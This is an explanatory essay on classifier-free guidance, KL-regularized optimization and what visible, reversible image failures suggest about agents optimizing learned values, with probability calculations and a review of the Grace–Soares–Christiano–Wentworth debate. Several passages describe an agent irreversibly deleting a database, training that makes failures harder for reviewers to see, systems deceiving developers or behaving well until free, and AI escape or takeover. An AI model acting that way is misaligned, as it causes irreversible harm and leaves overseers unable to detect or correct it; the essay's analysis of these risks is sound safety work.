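# Visible and Reversible Failures: What Image-Guidance Experiments Can Show About Agents That Optimize Values

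## Why generated images are used as evidence about learned values

Text-to-image generators are AI systems that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many have a setting, the guidance scale, that controls how strongly the system steers the picture toward the prompt. People who work on AI safety have argued about these generators because an AI system that acts on human values will probably have to learn them from data, much as an image generator learns what faces or cats look like, and then pursue what it has learned. Image generators let anyone observe a small version of that process, including what happens when the steering is too strong.

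Suppose a user asks an image generator for a photograph of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks and sets the guidance scale far too high. The picture has glaring colors, harsh contrast and fur that looks like plastic. The user sees the problem at once, deletes the file, lowers the scale and tries again, losing only a few seconds. When an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages) deleted a database at the company PocketOS, discarding the agent's output would not have undone the deletion.

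Image experiments offer some reassurance about learned values. The generators have clearly learned their subject and tolerate a fair amount of guidance. When the guidance is too strong, the damage is often obvious, and the bad image can be discarded with almost no harm. An agent's failure can go unreported, surface months later or be impossible to undo, so it is unclear how much of this reassurance applies to agents.

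### How guided generation works

Most of the generators in this debate are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to a large set of images and train a neural network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a clean image remains. The network's learned prior is the distribution of images it has picked up from its training data, before any push toward a target.

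Simply training the network on captioned images and then sampling with a prompt works worse than one might expect. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that such samples tend to be incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt even in large models, for reasons that remain unclear. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to do two jobs by blanking out the label on a random share of the training examples. The network can then predict noise with the label or without it. At every step of generation the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

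guided noise = unconditional noise + w × (conditional noise − unconditional noise)

Here w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1 it extrapolates beyond that prediction. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.20 at some pixel without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then w = 7.5 gives 0.95, more than three times the larger prediction. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in this form and describes the update as moving further toward the conditional model and away from the unconditional one. Ho and Salimans write it as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so their w is one less than the w used here, which matters when comparing settings across papers.

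A noise prediction, once rescaled and flipped in sign, estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the unconditional direction from the conditional one gives the direction in which the prompt becomes more probable given the image. The sampler therefore behaves as if it had a built-in classifier scoring how well the image fits the prompt, and w sets the weight of that score.

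An earlier method, by Dhariwal and Nichol, followed the gradient of a separately trained classifier. Ho and Salimans wanted to remove the classifier partly because following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a search for images that the classifier misjudges. Better scores on automated measures built on classifiers might then reflect only a successful attack. Ho and Salimans's method uses no classifier gradient. They add that the difference between two learned predictions is in general not the gradient of any classifier, so the "built-in classifier" is a way of reading the formula, not a component of the system.

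### Raising a score while staying near the prior

The link to agents runs through a second formula. Suppose a developer has a system whose behavior follows a learned prior π₀, and a score r that rates each output. The score is usually a proxy, an automated rating that stands in for what people want. Pushing it up without limit invites overoptimization, in which the proxy keeps rising while the real quality falls. A common precaution is to charge the system for moving away from where it started:

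maximize E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average score under the new distribution π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π₀), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts weight on things that π₀ rarely produces. The number β sets the price of departure. This is KL-regularized optimization, and it has an exact solution:

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

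To see why, we can divide the right-hand side by its total, Z, and call the result π\*. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the old distribution tilted toward high scores, where each output's probability is proportional to its prior probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

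A toy case shows how sharply the tilt can change the distribution. The prior produces an ordinary output 99 times in 100 and a strange one once, and the score is 0 for the ordinary output and 1 for the strange one. With β = 1, the strange output makes up 2.7% of the tilted distribution. With β = 0.2 it makes up 60%, and with β = 0.1 more than 99%. This shift is a success if the score was right about the strange output; otherwise, it is a failure that the penalty no longer prevents once β is small enough. An output that the prior never produces still has zero probability however small β becomes.

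If the score is the log-probability of the prompt given the image, and β = 1/w, the tilted distribution becomes p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w, which the guidance formula seems intended to sample from. Raising the guidance scale w therefore corresponds to reducing the penalty for departing from the prior. This is why guided images are treated as a working model of an agent that optimizes learned values under a penalty. Both start from a learned prior and push toward a target, with a single number setting the balance between them.

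The analogy between image guidance and reward optimization is imperfect even in theory, because the guidance score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Two images that both show a cat beyond doubt get the same bonus for the label "cat," so their relative odds stay the same as under the prior, whatever the guidance weight w. A reward model's rating of an agent's work need not have such a ceiling near ordinary behavior, and may keep rising as the work gets stranger.

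### Why practical guidance only approximates the tilt

Guided generators do not sample from the tilted distribution, because guidance tilts the already noisy distribution at each noise level separately. Correct sampling would require tilting the clean distribution first and then adding noise, which gives a different result. Ho and Salimans describe guided samples as approximate. Bradley and Nakkiran showed the difference in two simple examples, solving one exactly and simulating the other.

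In the first of these, the "images" are single numbers. Without a prompt they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and with the prompt a narrower one with variance 1. At guidance scale w, the correct tilted distribution has variance 2/(w + 1), or 0.33 at w = 5. Bradley and Nakkiran derived what two standard samplers produce at that setting. DDPM, which adds fresh randomness at each step, gives a variance of about 0.22, and DDIM, which does not, gives 0.06. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance. With guidance, both make the distribution too narrow, DDIM far more than DDPM, although the prior, the prompt and the guidance scale are the same.

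Their second example bears more directly on overcooked images. The data form two well-separated clusters, and the prompt specifies one of them. Anything near that cluster already matches the prompt almost certainly, so the score is at its ceiling, and the correct tilted distribution, which an ideal optimizer under a KL penalty would produce, hardly differs from the ordinary conditional one. Bradley and Nakkiran ran both samplers with an exact noise predictor in place of a trained network. With either sampler, guidance still shifted the samples' average away from the cluster's true center, and with DDIM it also made the bell shape lopsided.

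Other theoretical work finds the same kind of displacement. In a toy example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), moderate guidance can bring the average of the samples closer to the right part of the data, but at a setting of 5 the clouds of samples become too narrow and some land where the original data are improbable. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews 2024 results showing that, in a simple one-dimensional case, strong guidance gathers samples at the edges of the distribution, and small errors in the network's estimates can push them well outside it. However, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) reports that Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues showed that guidance recovers the right conditional distribution in the limit of infinitely many dimensions,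 with corrections to mean and variance when the number is finite. Because images have many dimensions, the one-dimensional examples show that distortion can occur but may exaggerate its size in practice.

Some of the damage in an image generated with too much guidance comes from the sampler and its approximations, and would appear even if the score were flawless. Such damage is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the target incorrectly. An undamaged image generated with moderate guidance is decent evidence about this kind of sampling, but it does not directly test what an agent would do if it maximized a learned score by some other method.

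### The argument about faces

The comparison between generated images and human values comes from a dispute over whether value is "fragile." Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by almost-right values could be worth almost nothing. In one of his examples, if boredom is missing from the list of values, the preferred future might be a single excellent experience repeated forever. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs the most formal version he knows of this argument. A slightly wrong measure of value may track the true one across familiar cases. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the two measures can diverge, and the option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better than a random one. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why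 the two measures diverge.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thought the boredom example shows that value does badly when one component drops to zero, but is little evidence about small errors spread across a learned whole. Human faces could be called fragile by the same standard, she wrote, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But systems trained on photographs of faces do not leave out the nose. Grace pointed to a website of computer-generated faces, almost none of them blatantly abnormal, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. On her account, an adult who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake as a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory, whereas training on data is a different procedure.

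Grace's claim has a condition that later retellings can omit. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, the remaining error may be small enough to accept. She said the error could be larger if training examples are limited, or if training produces a system with quite different goals that behaves well only until it has its freedom. She conceded that the error is probably unacceptable if the second problem is real, and the face generators have no bearing on that problem.

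Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, replied that he would be impressed when the image a system rates as most face-like looked human. Asked to expand, he granted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but he thought the most face-like thing possible does not much resemble a human face. Among other objections, he questioned whether anyone can aim a system at a human concept in the first place.

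Participants then debated what "most face-like" should mean. It could mean the most typical face the generator can make. Setting the generator's random input to zero gives roughly that, and the result is an ordinary human face. It could also mean the image that a face-detecting network scores highest. Several participants expected that search to produce something horrible, though one of them acknowledged not having tried it. Defenders of Grace's analogy said that only the first reading matches how people use generators. A diffusion model draws from a distribution of realistic images rather than maximizing face-likeness, and engineers could build planning systems that draw from a distribution of realistic futures in the same way.

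Soares's side answered that a planner needs more than the ability to produce typical examples. Someone who wants a superb essay doesn't want the most probable one, and needs a measure of quality that stays accurate even in a hard search for essays that score well. Such a measure is harder to learn than how to produce typical examples. The generators that Grace cited had learned to produce typical examples, which doesn't guarantee that they had learned such a measure.

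Both sides made concessions about the intermediate case, guided generation. A critic of the analogy accepted that guidance puts pressure on a target, limited by distance from the prior, and compared it with training a language model for essay quality under a KL penalty. A defender noted that in planners built on diffusion models, giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Whether generators optimize is therefore a matter of degree, which β measures in the second formula above. Grace's faces used no added score, so β is infinite. Guided generation falls between that case and Soares's test, where β approaches zero or the prior is dropped entirely.

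The critic and the defender still disagreed about whether useful agents can stay in that middle ground. The critic argued that the penalty improves quality by keeping outputs typical of the training data, which works for faces because they are common in the data, but that plans for doing something new are uncommon by definition. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce faces under guidance only with great difficulty, or would produce grotesque ones. The defender answered that a planner could widen its prior by retraining on the results of its own plans, and that people manage to plan unfamiliar things without disaster. The critic's prediction can at least be tested, and the result would be better evidence about novel goals than any number of good portraits from a model trained on millions of faces.

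The discussion hardly touched on another difference that shaped the evidence everyone was using. Grace immediately recognized the green goo as a bad face and could reload the page, but people may be much worse at recognizing a bad world and may not be able to undo it.

### Seeing a failure and undoing it

Visibility and reversibility are separate advantages and need separate definitions. A failure's *visibility* to a given checker has two measurable parts: detection probability, the chance that the checker notices the failure, and detection delay, the time between the failure and its discovery. A failure is highly visible when the ordinary check catches it nearly every time and before anything depends on the result. The same failure may be obvious to one checker and invisible to another, so a claim about visibility is incomplete unless it names the checker.

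*Reversibility* is the extent to which the change caused by a failure can be undone or compensated for. The best case is restoration, which returns things exactly to how they were. When restoration is impossible, compensation may still be possible. For example, a refund corrects a wrong charge but doesn't make up for the customer's wasted afternoon. Some failures allow neither. The definition should also include cost and time, because a restoration that takes three weeks of expert labor differs from one that takes a single keypress.

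Neither property implies the other, and all four combinations occur.

| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | A draft image has garish colors, and the user deletes it. | An agent erases the only copy of a live database, and the application stops working within seconds. |
| **Hard to see** | An agent enters a plausible wrong figure in a spreadsheet that keeps every earlier version. | An agent emails a customer's private file to the wrong address, and nobody compares the address with the request. |

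Whether an output can be reversed depends on what people have done with it as well as on what kind of system made it, so images don't all belong in the top left cell, and agents don't all belong in the others. Deleting a draft image removes it, but once the image is published, other people may have saved it or remember it, and deleting the original won't change that. The same is true of what agents do. When an agent edits a file under version control, which records every change, a person can restore the old text exactly. But if the agent emails the edited text, someone can send a correction only after the recipient has read it.

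Visibility and reversibility also interact. People can't reverse an error they haven't noticed, so the wrong figure in the spreadsheet stays wrong for as long as it looks right. Meanwhile, other people may base decisions on it, and restoring an earlier version of the spreadsheet doesn't undo those decisions. Delay can also make a reversible error irreversible. If a company keeps its backups for thirty days, it can't use them to repair a corruption that someone finds on the thirty-first. Noticing a failure promptly, however, doesn't help recover a database that has no other copy.

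A fair comparison between images and agents therefore has to use outputs at the same stage, such as a draft image and a draft email awaiting a person's approval. Comparing a draft image with a sent email mixes the difference between pictures and actions with the difference between private work and work that has already gone out. Much of the apparent safety of image generation comes from the wait for approval.

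## What seeing and undoing failures contribute, in theory

When people can see a system's failures, they can measure how often it fails and throw away its bad outputs. Each failure does little harm if they can also undo it, however often the system fails. A short probability calculation quantifies both benefits and shows that visibility and reversibility each help much less without the other.

### What a clean test record shows

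Suppose a team tests a system n times and sees no failures. On each trial the system fails with an unknown probability p, and a checker notices a failure with detection probability d. A trial therefore produces a noticed failure with probability p × d, and the chance that all n trials look clean is

(1 − pd)^n

Even an unreliable system will sometimes get through a short test. The team can ask how high p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving gives, to a close approximation,

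p ≈ 3/(n × d)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3% if the checker notices every failure. If the checker notices only one failure in twenty, the bound is 6%, and the team would need 20,000 clean trials to bring it back to 0.3%. If the checker notices fewer than three failures in a thousand, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so the 1,000 trials don't rule out any failure rate.

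The same point holds when deciding between two possible failure rates, such as one in 100 trials and one in 10,000. With a checker that catches every failure, a clean record of 1,000 trials is about 21,000 times more likely at the lower rate, which settles the question for most purposes. With a checker that catches one failure in twenty, such a record is only about 1.6 times more likely at the lower rate. Someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 38%.

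These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the failure rate stays constant. They also assume that the team knows d, which is often the hardest condition to meet. A team can estimate d by planting known failures and counting how many the checker catches, but it can plant only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of. Without an estimate of d, a clean record limits only the product pd, so the team can't use it to tell a system that rarely fails from one whose failures rarely show.

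Checkers also filter. If people reject every flawed output that they notice and accept everything else, the bad share of the accepted outputs is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

The numerator counts the failures that the checker accepts, and the denominator counts everything it accepts. In the table below, the filtering column assumes a system that fails three times in ten, and the upper bound assumes 1,000 trials without a failure.

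| Detection probability | Upper bound on failure rate after 1,000 clean trials | Bad share of accepted outputs when p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.33% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 3% | 27.8% |
| 5% | 6% | 28.9% |

A checker who catches nine failures in ten turns a poor generator into a fairly good source of pictures, but catching only one in ten is barely better than accepting everything. The formula assumes that the checker never rejects a good output. False alarms waste good work and weaken the filter. If a checker rejects good and bad outputs equally often, the share of bad outputs among those accepted does not change.

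### How delay lets failures pile up

People discover some failures only after a long delay. If a system produces two failures a day and people find each one after half a day, about one failure is undiscovered at any moment. If finding each one takes sixty days, about 120 are undiscovered. The number of undiscovered failures is roughly the daily rate multiplied by the average delay, provided both have been steady for longer than the delay.

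When discovery is slow, nobody finds a failure for the first sixty days, so the system's record looks perfect while the 120 failures accumulate. Delay also limits how often people can learn. A team that must see the results of one repair before trying the next can complete about 730 rounds a year when results take half a day, and six when they take sixty days.

The calculation assumes that people eventually find every failure. If two failures occur each day and one in ten is never found, 73 failures will be permanently hidden after a year, in addition to those that people have yet to find.

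A failure can also be discovered too late to repair, as can happen at the company that keeps its backups for thirty days. Suppose discovery takes sixty days on average and an undiscovered failure has the same chance of being discovered each day, however old it is. Then only 39% of failures are discovered within thirty days. The company can't use its backups to repair the other 61%, even if the backups are flawless.

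### What a failure costs when people can undo it

Being able to undo a failure reduces the harm it does without changing how likely it is. Suppose three images in ten come out badly and the user can redraw without losing anything. If the draws are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. A user who can recognize a good picture needs about 1.4 draws on average to get one.

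The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the model can never draw what one prompt in ten describes and fails on about 22% of attempts at the rest. The overall failure rate is still 30%, but the chance that ten redraws all fail is now 10%, because redrawing never fixes the impossible prompts.

Redrawing also does little for a user who can't see the flaw. Someone who redraws until a picture looks right will end up with a bad picture at the rate given by the filtering formula. At a detection probability of 10%, that rate is 27.8%, no matter how many attempts are available.

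If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that nobody can undo, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The agent's user will therefore probably suffer a permanent loss. The image generator fails 300 times as often per attempt, but its user almost always gets a good picture in the end.

Noticing a failure at once doesn't reduce the 63% chance of having one, but it can prevent repeats. At a failure rate of 1%, a thousand actions produce ten failures on average if nobody is watching, but almost always just one if the operator stops the agent after the first. Independence matters here too. If all the failures have one cause, such as a misread instruction, the chance of any failure may be lower, but failures will tend to occur together.

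To have a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 irreversible actions without a failure, the agent must fail no more than about once in 20,000 actions. Showing this by testing alone takes about 60,000 trials with no detected failures if the checker is perfect, and about 1.2 million if it detects only one failure in twenty.

Two people discussing Grace's faces disagreed over how reassuring a low failure rate should be. One had thought that perhaps 70% of very capable AI systems would aim at a worthless future, and said he would be much happier with a mistake rate of one in a million. The other answered that the world will run many such systems through many decisions, so something will eventually go wrong. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, a million independent decisions give a 63% chance of at least one. The first person's relief is reasonable if each mistake does limited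 damage, because mistakes would be rare, but much less reasonable if one mistake is enough to ruin everything.

### Why each benefit depends on the other

To see how the two benefits combine, suppose an agent fails on 1% of its actions. If someone catches the failure promptly, undoing it costs $5; otherwise the damage is $1,000. The expected loss per action is

p × [d × cost if caught + (1 − d) × cost if missed]

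| | Checker catches 95% of failures | Checker catches 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| People can undo a caught failure for $5 | $0.55 | $9.50 |
| Nobody can undo the failure | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The ability to undo failures saves $9.45 per action with the good checker but only 50 cents with the poor one. A company that invests in backups and rollback tools therefore gains very little if it has no way to notice errors. When nobody can undo a failure, better checking after the action saves nothing on that action, although the company may still learn from it. The same check can save money if it happens before the action, because the checker can then prevent the failure.

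A private draft image is safer than any case in the table, because even a flaw that viewers miss does almost no harm until someone uses the image.

### Judging faces and judging worlds

Several people who discussed Grace's argument objected that humans recognize faces far better than they recognize good worlds. A plan might look wonderful to the people who label the training data, and to a network trained on their labels, and still have awful results. One commenter replied that people aren't perfect at recognizing faces either, and suggested that agreement is more relevant, because people agree much more about what counts as a face than about what counts as a good world. This matters because better information can correct a reviewer who is mistaken about the facts, but it may not help when reviewers disagree about what is good.

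The gap is partly due to the task itself. If every viewer takes a picture for a portrait of a human face, it is most of what anyone wanted. The owner of a diamond in a guarded room wants the diamond, and a camera image is only evidence that it is still there. A thief could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the image would still look right. Much of an agent's work is more like guarding the diamond than making the portrait, because a report or a screen can look right while the underlying state is wrong.

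Judging an action also takes more steps than judging a picture. The reviewer has to predict the action's outcome and then decide whether that outcome is good, and either step can go wrong. One participant proposed a scorer that gives high marks only to outcomes that people confidently call good, and low marks whenever people are unsure or disagree. The other replied that a capable system could propose outcomes that people would confidently misjudge. The scorer would still help when people know they are unsure, but it would not catch their confident errors.

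The strength of this argument against the comparison with faces depends on how often people can check an agent's results more easily than they could produce them. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, maintains that checking results is much easier than producing them in virtually every field of practical research and development. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives an opposing example in which a medieval lord watches an enemy technologist make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which is right, and hearing the advisers debate doesn't give it to him. He could test the powder, but that would mean mixing explosives in his yard on the instructions of an adviser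 he doesn't trust.

Both claims can be true, because some tasks are easier to check than others. A programmer can run an agent's code against tests, and a clerk can compare a changed record with the request. There is no equally quick way to find out whether a new drug policy will make a country better off. The recognizer argument is therefore a strong objection to using faces as evidence about large, unfamiliar plans, but a fairly weak one for tasks whose results people can inspect directly. The argument shows that people would have more trouble finding out whether an AI system had learned bad values, but not that the system will learn them.

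However, errors in human judgment can enter twice, because reviewers supply the labels from which the scorer learns and later check the behavior it has shaped. A scorer that copies reviewers perfectly also copies their blind spots, so the same reviewers may find nothing wrong with the result. This hardly matters when the label is "face," because the blind spots are small.

### Retraining the scorer as the generator improves

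A defender of the comparison with generators argued that the scorer need not stay frozen while an ever stronger planner searches it for weaknesses, because developers can keep retraining it on whatever the planner produces. The defender added that networks could recognize images at a superhuman level long before any network could generate realistic ones. If plans follow the same pattern, good judges of plans will arrive before good planners. Christiano similarly thinks that probably no fixed reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible, and he is most optimistic about training on a reward function that gets smarter alongside the agent.

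This is a good answer to arguments that assume a frozen scorer, and image generators support it. They are as good as they are partly because developers spent years seeing bad outputs and repeatedly correcting the models. Developers could work this way because each bad picture did almost no harm. However, the same history makes the faces weaker evidence about systems that people will have to get right without so many corrections.

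The main reply is that retraining needs someone to label the failures. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. If they detect 90% of the bad outputs, they mark 10 as good, but if they detect only 5%, they mark 95 as good, and the next version of the scorer learns from those wrong labels. Repeating the procedure won't remove the error, because the scorer is trained on it again each round. If the labels stop altogether, the scorer stops improving, and the generator can keep searching for outputs that the scorer rates too highly.

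Labeling images takes little work (the next section describes a scorer built from about 200 labeled images), and the labelers can see most of what they need. But the right label for an agent's action may depend on what happens two months later. If the developers replace the agent every month, those labels will describe a version two generations old.

The defender also proposed avoiding the danger by letting the system make its mistakes in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. A simulation does make failures reversible. It can also make them easier to see, because the people running it can inspect every variable and speed up time so that slow consequences appear within hours. But this works only for consequences that the simulation includes, and reviewers still have to recognize which outcomes are bad.

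Retraining is therefore most useful when something else also makes reviewers more likely to detect failures, such as more time, better instruments, help from other AI systems, or access to the actual state of the database instead of the agent's description. A person who finds a new kind of failure can train the scorer to catch it in thousands of other outputs, which is an advantage of learned scorers over manual review.

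### Training against what reviewers notice

Correcting the failures that people see can change which failures remain. Suppose 9% of a system's outputs have obvious failures, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 1% have subtle failures, which they catch 5% of the time. Assume each round of training removes the fraction of each kind that reviewers catch.

After two rounds, conspicuous failures have fallen from 9% to 0.09%, while subtle ones have fallen only from 1% to 0.9%. The true failure rate has dropped by a factor of ten, from 10% to about 1%, but the rate reviewers observe has dropped by a factor of 65, from 8.15% to 0.13%. Reviewers originally caught 82% of failures and now catch 13% of those that remain. The system has improved much less than its record suggests, and anyone who assumes that d is still 82% will be badly overconfident.

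In this version, training never makes a subtle failure more common. Wentworth worries about a worse process, which he illustrates with a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, so customers have the same trouble as before but the company can no longer see it. Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of what it does, creates the same incentive. Some problems get fixed, and the rest become harder to see. He adds that this doesn't require a clever or deceptive system, because the training favors whatever reviewers systematically overlook.

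In the example above, this could mean that a third of the conspicuous failures become subtle and the other two thirds disappear. The true failure rate is then 4%, of which reviewers see 0.2%. This system still fails less than half as often as the original, so whether the training was a mistake depends on how much worse a hidden failure is than a visible one. If a visible failure costs $5 to fix and a hidden one costs $1,000, the trained system does far more damage. If both are bad drafts that somebody will delete, the trained system is better.

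An obvious objection is that real organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth agrees that they do, but answers that such organizations often discover their problems through a disaster, and that twentieth-century abilities were not enough to wipe out the species. The objection still somewhat weakens the claim that hidden problems always prevail, because organizations also have auditors, competitors and angry customers, whose information doesn't pass through the dashboard. Similarly, a check outside the training process can remain as likely to detect a problem even when the reviewers have become less likely to.

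Outside checks help less when nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works, but people later realize that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The system would have said so if asked, but testing the generator as a power supply would never have raised the question. His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory trial couldn't have revealed the harm, because detecting it would have required studying whole populations for decades.

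Wentworth also quotes an earlier post in which Christiano separates goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. For example, a system can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick, reliable signal shows when it has succeeded. An image generator's user usually has the first kind of goal, since they can tell in about a second whether a picture pleases them.

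### When the first serious failure may be the last

People can learn from a failure, however visible it is, only if somebody survives it and can act on the lesson. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considered disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes by experiencing many of them. Extinction allows no second chance, so Bostrom rejected trial and error for such risks and called for foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices for prevention in advance.

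In his footnotes, Bostrom allows for some learning from smaller cases. Impacts by small meteors, for example, help scientists estimate the probability of one that would destroy our species. But he thought most of the serious risks have no such precedent. Whether an image experiment, or a failure by today's agents, can teach us about a much larger failure depends on whether the same process produces both. An overcooked picture and a disastrous plan may both come from pushing a learned score too hard, but they also differ in many other ways, while small and large meteors differ mainly in size.

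Yudkowsky made the AI version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's). He argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try," the first time they operate a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. By getting alignment right, he means that the system doesn't kill everyone. He accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, and he expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

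His case therefore depends on how well lessons from safe systems apply to dangerous ones. He expects some problems to appear only in more capable systems, and others to return after an early patch has suppressed them. One such problem is a system that behaves better in order to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem appears about midway through all the problems superintelligence will bring, around half of the others will first appear after it.

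In the earlier formula, a problem that can't arise in the test has a detection probability of zero, so a clean record puts no limit on it, however large n becomes. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, under safe conditions. According to the MIRI list, this would work only if developers foresaw all of the problems, succeeded in producing them, and found solutions that still hold in the real case. Yudkowsky doubts that they can do all three.

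Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn things before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that there will be such a try and the claim that nothing can be learned beforehand. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures, theoretical questions to work on, and standards for understanding the inside of a network that they can't yet meet. He argues that they can also study deception in advance. If they don't solve it, they die regardless of what other problems exist, but solving it would let them go on to study those problems. He also disputes that there will be a sudden leap from safe training to dangerous use. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a big jump.

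Christiano concedes, however, that developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also concedes that they won't learn clearly from experience which small experiments are good analogies for the real danger. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the scientific question less. People could therefore learn the right lesson from an overcooked picture and still have no pressing reason to apply it to a profitable agent.

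Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that some first critical tries are harmless. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is relying on it not being poisoned and couldn't learn from being wrong, but poison is very unlikely. The danger comes from combining an irreversible outcome with a substantial chance of failure. People also sometimes succeed at complicated things the first time, such as the moon landing, by practicing in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. For Carlsmith, a core part of the worry is that such practice may not work for AI, which is a separate claim from saying that the first critical try has to succeed.

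Carlsmith ties the critical moment to the point at which AI systems could take power from humanity if they tried. This could be a single system, a group that coordinates, or many systems that seek power separately. If they act separately, timing matters a great deal, because people may be able to deal with one escaped agent before another escapes. By the delay calculation, if discovery takes sixty days, a gap of six months between escapes leaves about four months for repair, while a gap of a few days leaves none. Carlsmith argues that people should try to keep any single system from ever having enough power to take over alone, which would remove one kind of critical try.

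A safety strategy can also aim directly at detecting and correcting failures. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes giving top priority to safeguards that let developers change course if they have built or deployed a misaligned model. In principle, several moderate checks can combine into a strong one. If five independent checks each catch half of all failures, together they catch about 97%. But if all five rely on the same misleading report from the agent, they may catch no more than one check would.

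*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), written partly in response to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that mostly accepts correction in familiar settings, and iterate carefully until it accepts correction everywhere. The paper takes this possibility seriously but still considers it reckless to try to build a superintelligence this way. A system that accepts correction would keep many failures reversible, so each round of iteration would make the next one safer. The difficulty is that the developers' evidence would come from familiar settings, and it may not predict how the system behaves in the unfamiliar settings where the danger lies.

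The main question in the debate is therefore whether failures in safe settings have the same causes as failures in dangerous ones. Image experiments are about as safe as a setting can be. They can give early warning of overoptimization, but they show almost nothing about deliberate concealment, because a diffusion model has no plan it could protect by looking harmless.

### What it is worth to keep the choice open

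We can treat irreversibility as a matter of degree and take it into account even when the risk isn't existential. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the choice between developing wild land now and waiting. Development is permanent, while waiting leaves both choices available later, when people may know more about what the land is worth. They showed that comparing average benefits and costs as they appear today overstates the case for developing immediately, because it ignores the value of being able to act on later information. This result holds even for people who aren't averse to risk.

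For example, an agent might have permission to delete a company's old records. Keeping them costs $10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that the company will need them in the second year, in which case they would be worth $150.

- If the agent deletes them now, the company saves $20.
- If the company keeps them for both years regardless, it saves nothing and gets an average of $15 from the chance that it needs them.
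- If the company waits a year, learns whether it will need the records, and deletes them only if it won't, it saves $9 on average in the second year and still gets the $15, for a total of $24.

Deleting the records now is worth more than keeping them regardless, and waiting for the new information is worth more than either. The option value is the $9 that the information adds to keeping the records. Reversibility has this value only if the information arrives while the choice is still open. If the chance of finding out before the second year is q, waiting is worth $15 + $9q on average, which exceeds the $20 from immediate deletion only when q is above about 56%. A company that seldom finds out which records it needs would do better to delete them now.

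Waiting can also cost too much. If storage costs $15 a year, deleting the records immediately saves $30 and waiting yields $28.50, so the company should delete them now even though it can't get them back. The calculation also assumes that the company knows which action is permanent and roughly how likely each outcome is. An agent that mistakes a permanent deletion for a move to the trash folder won't pause before deleting.

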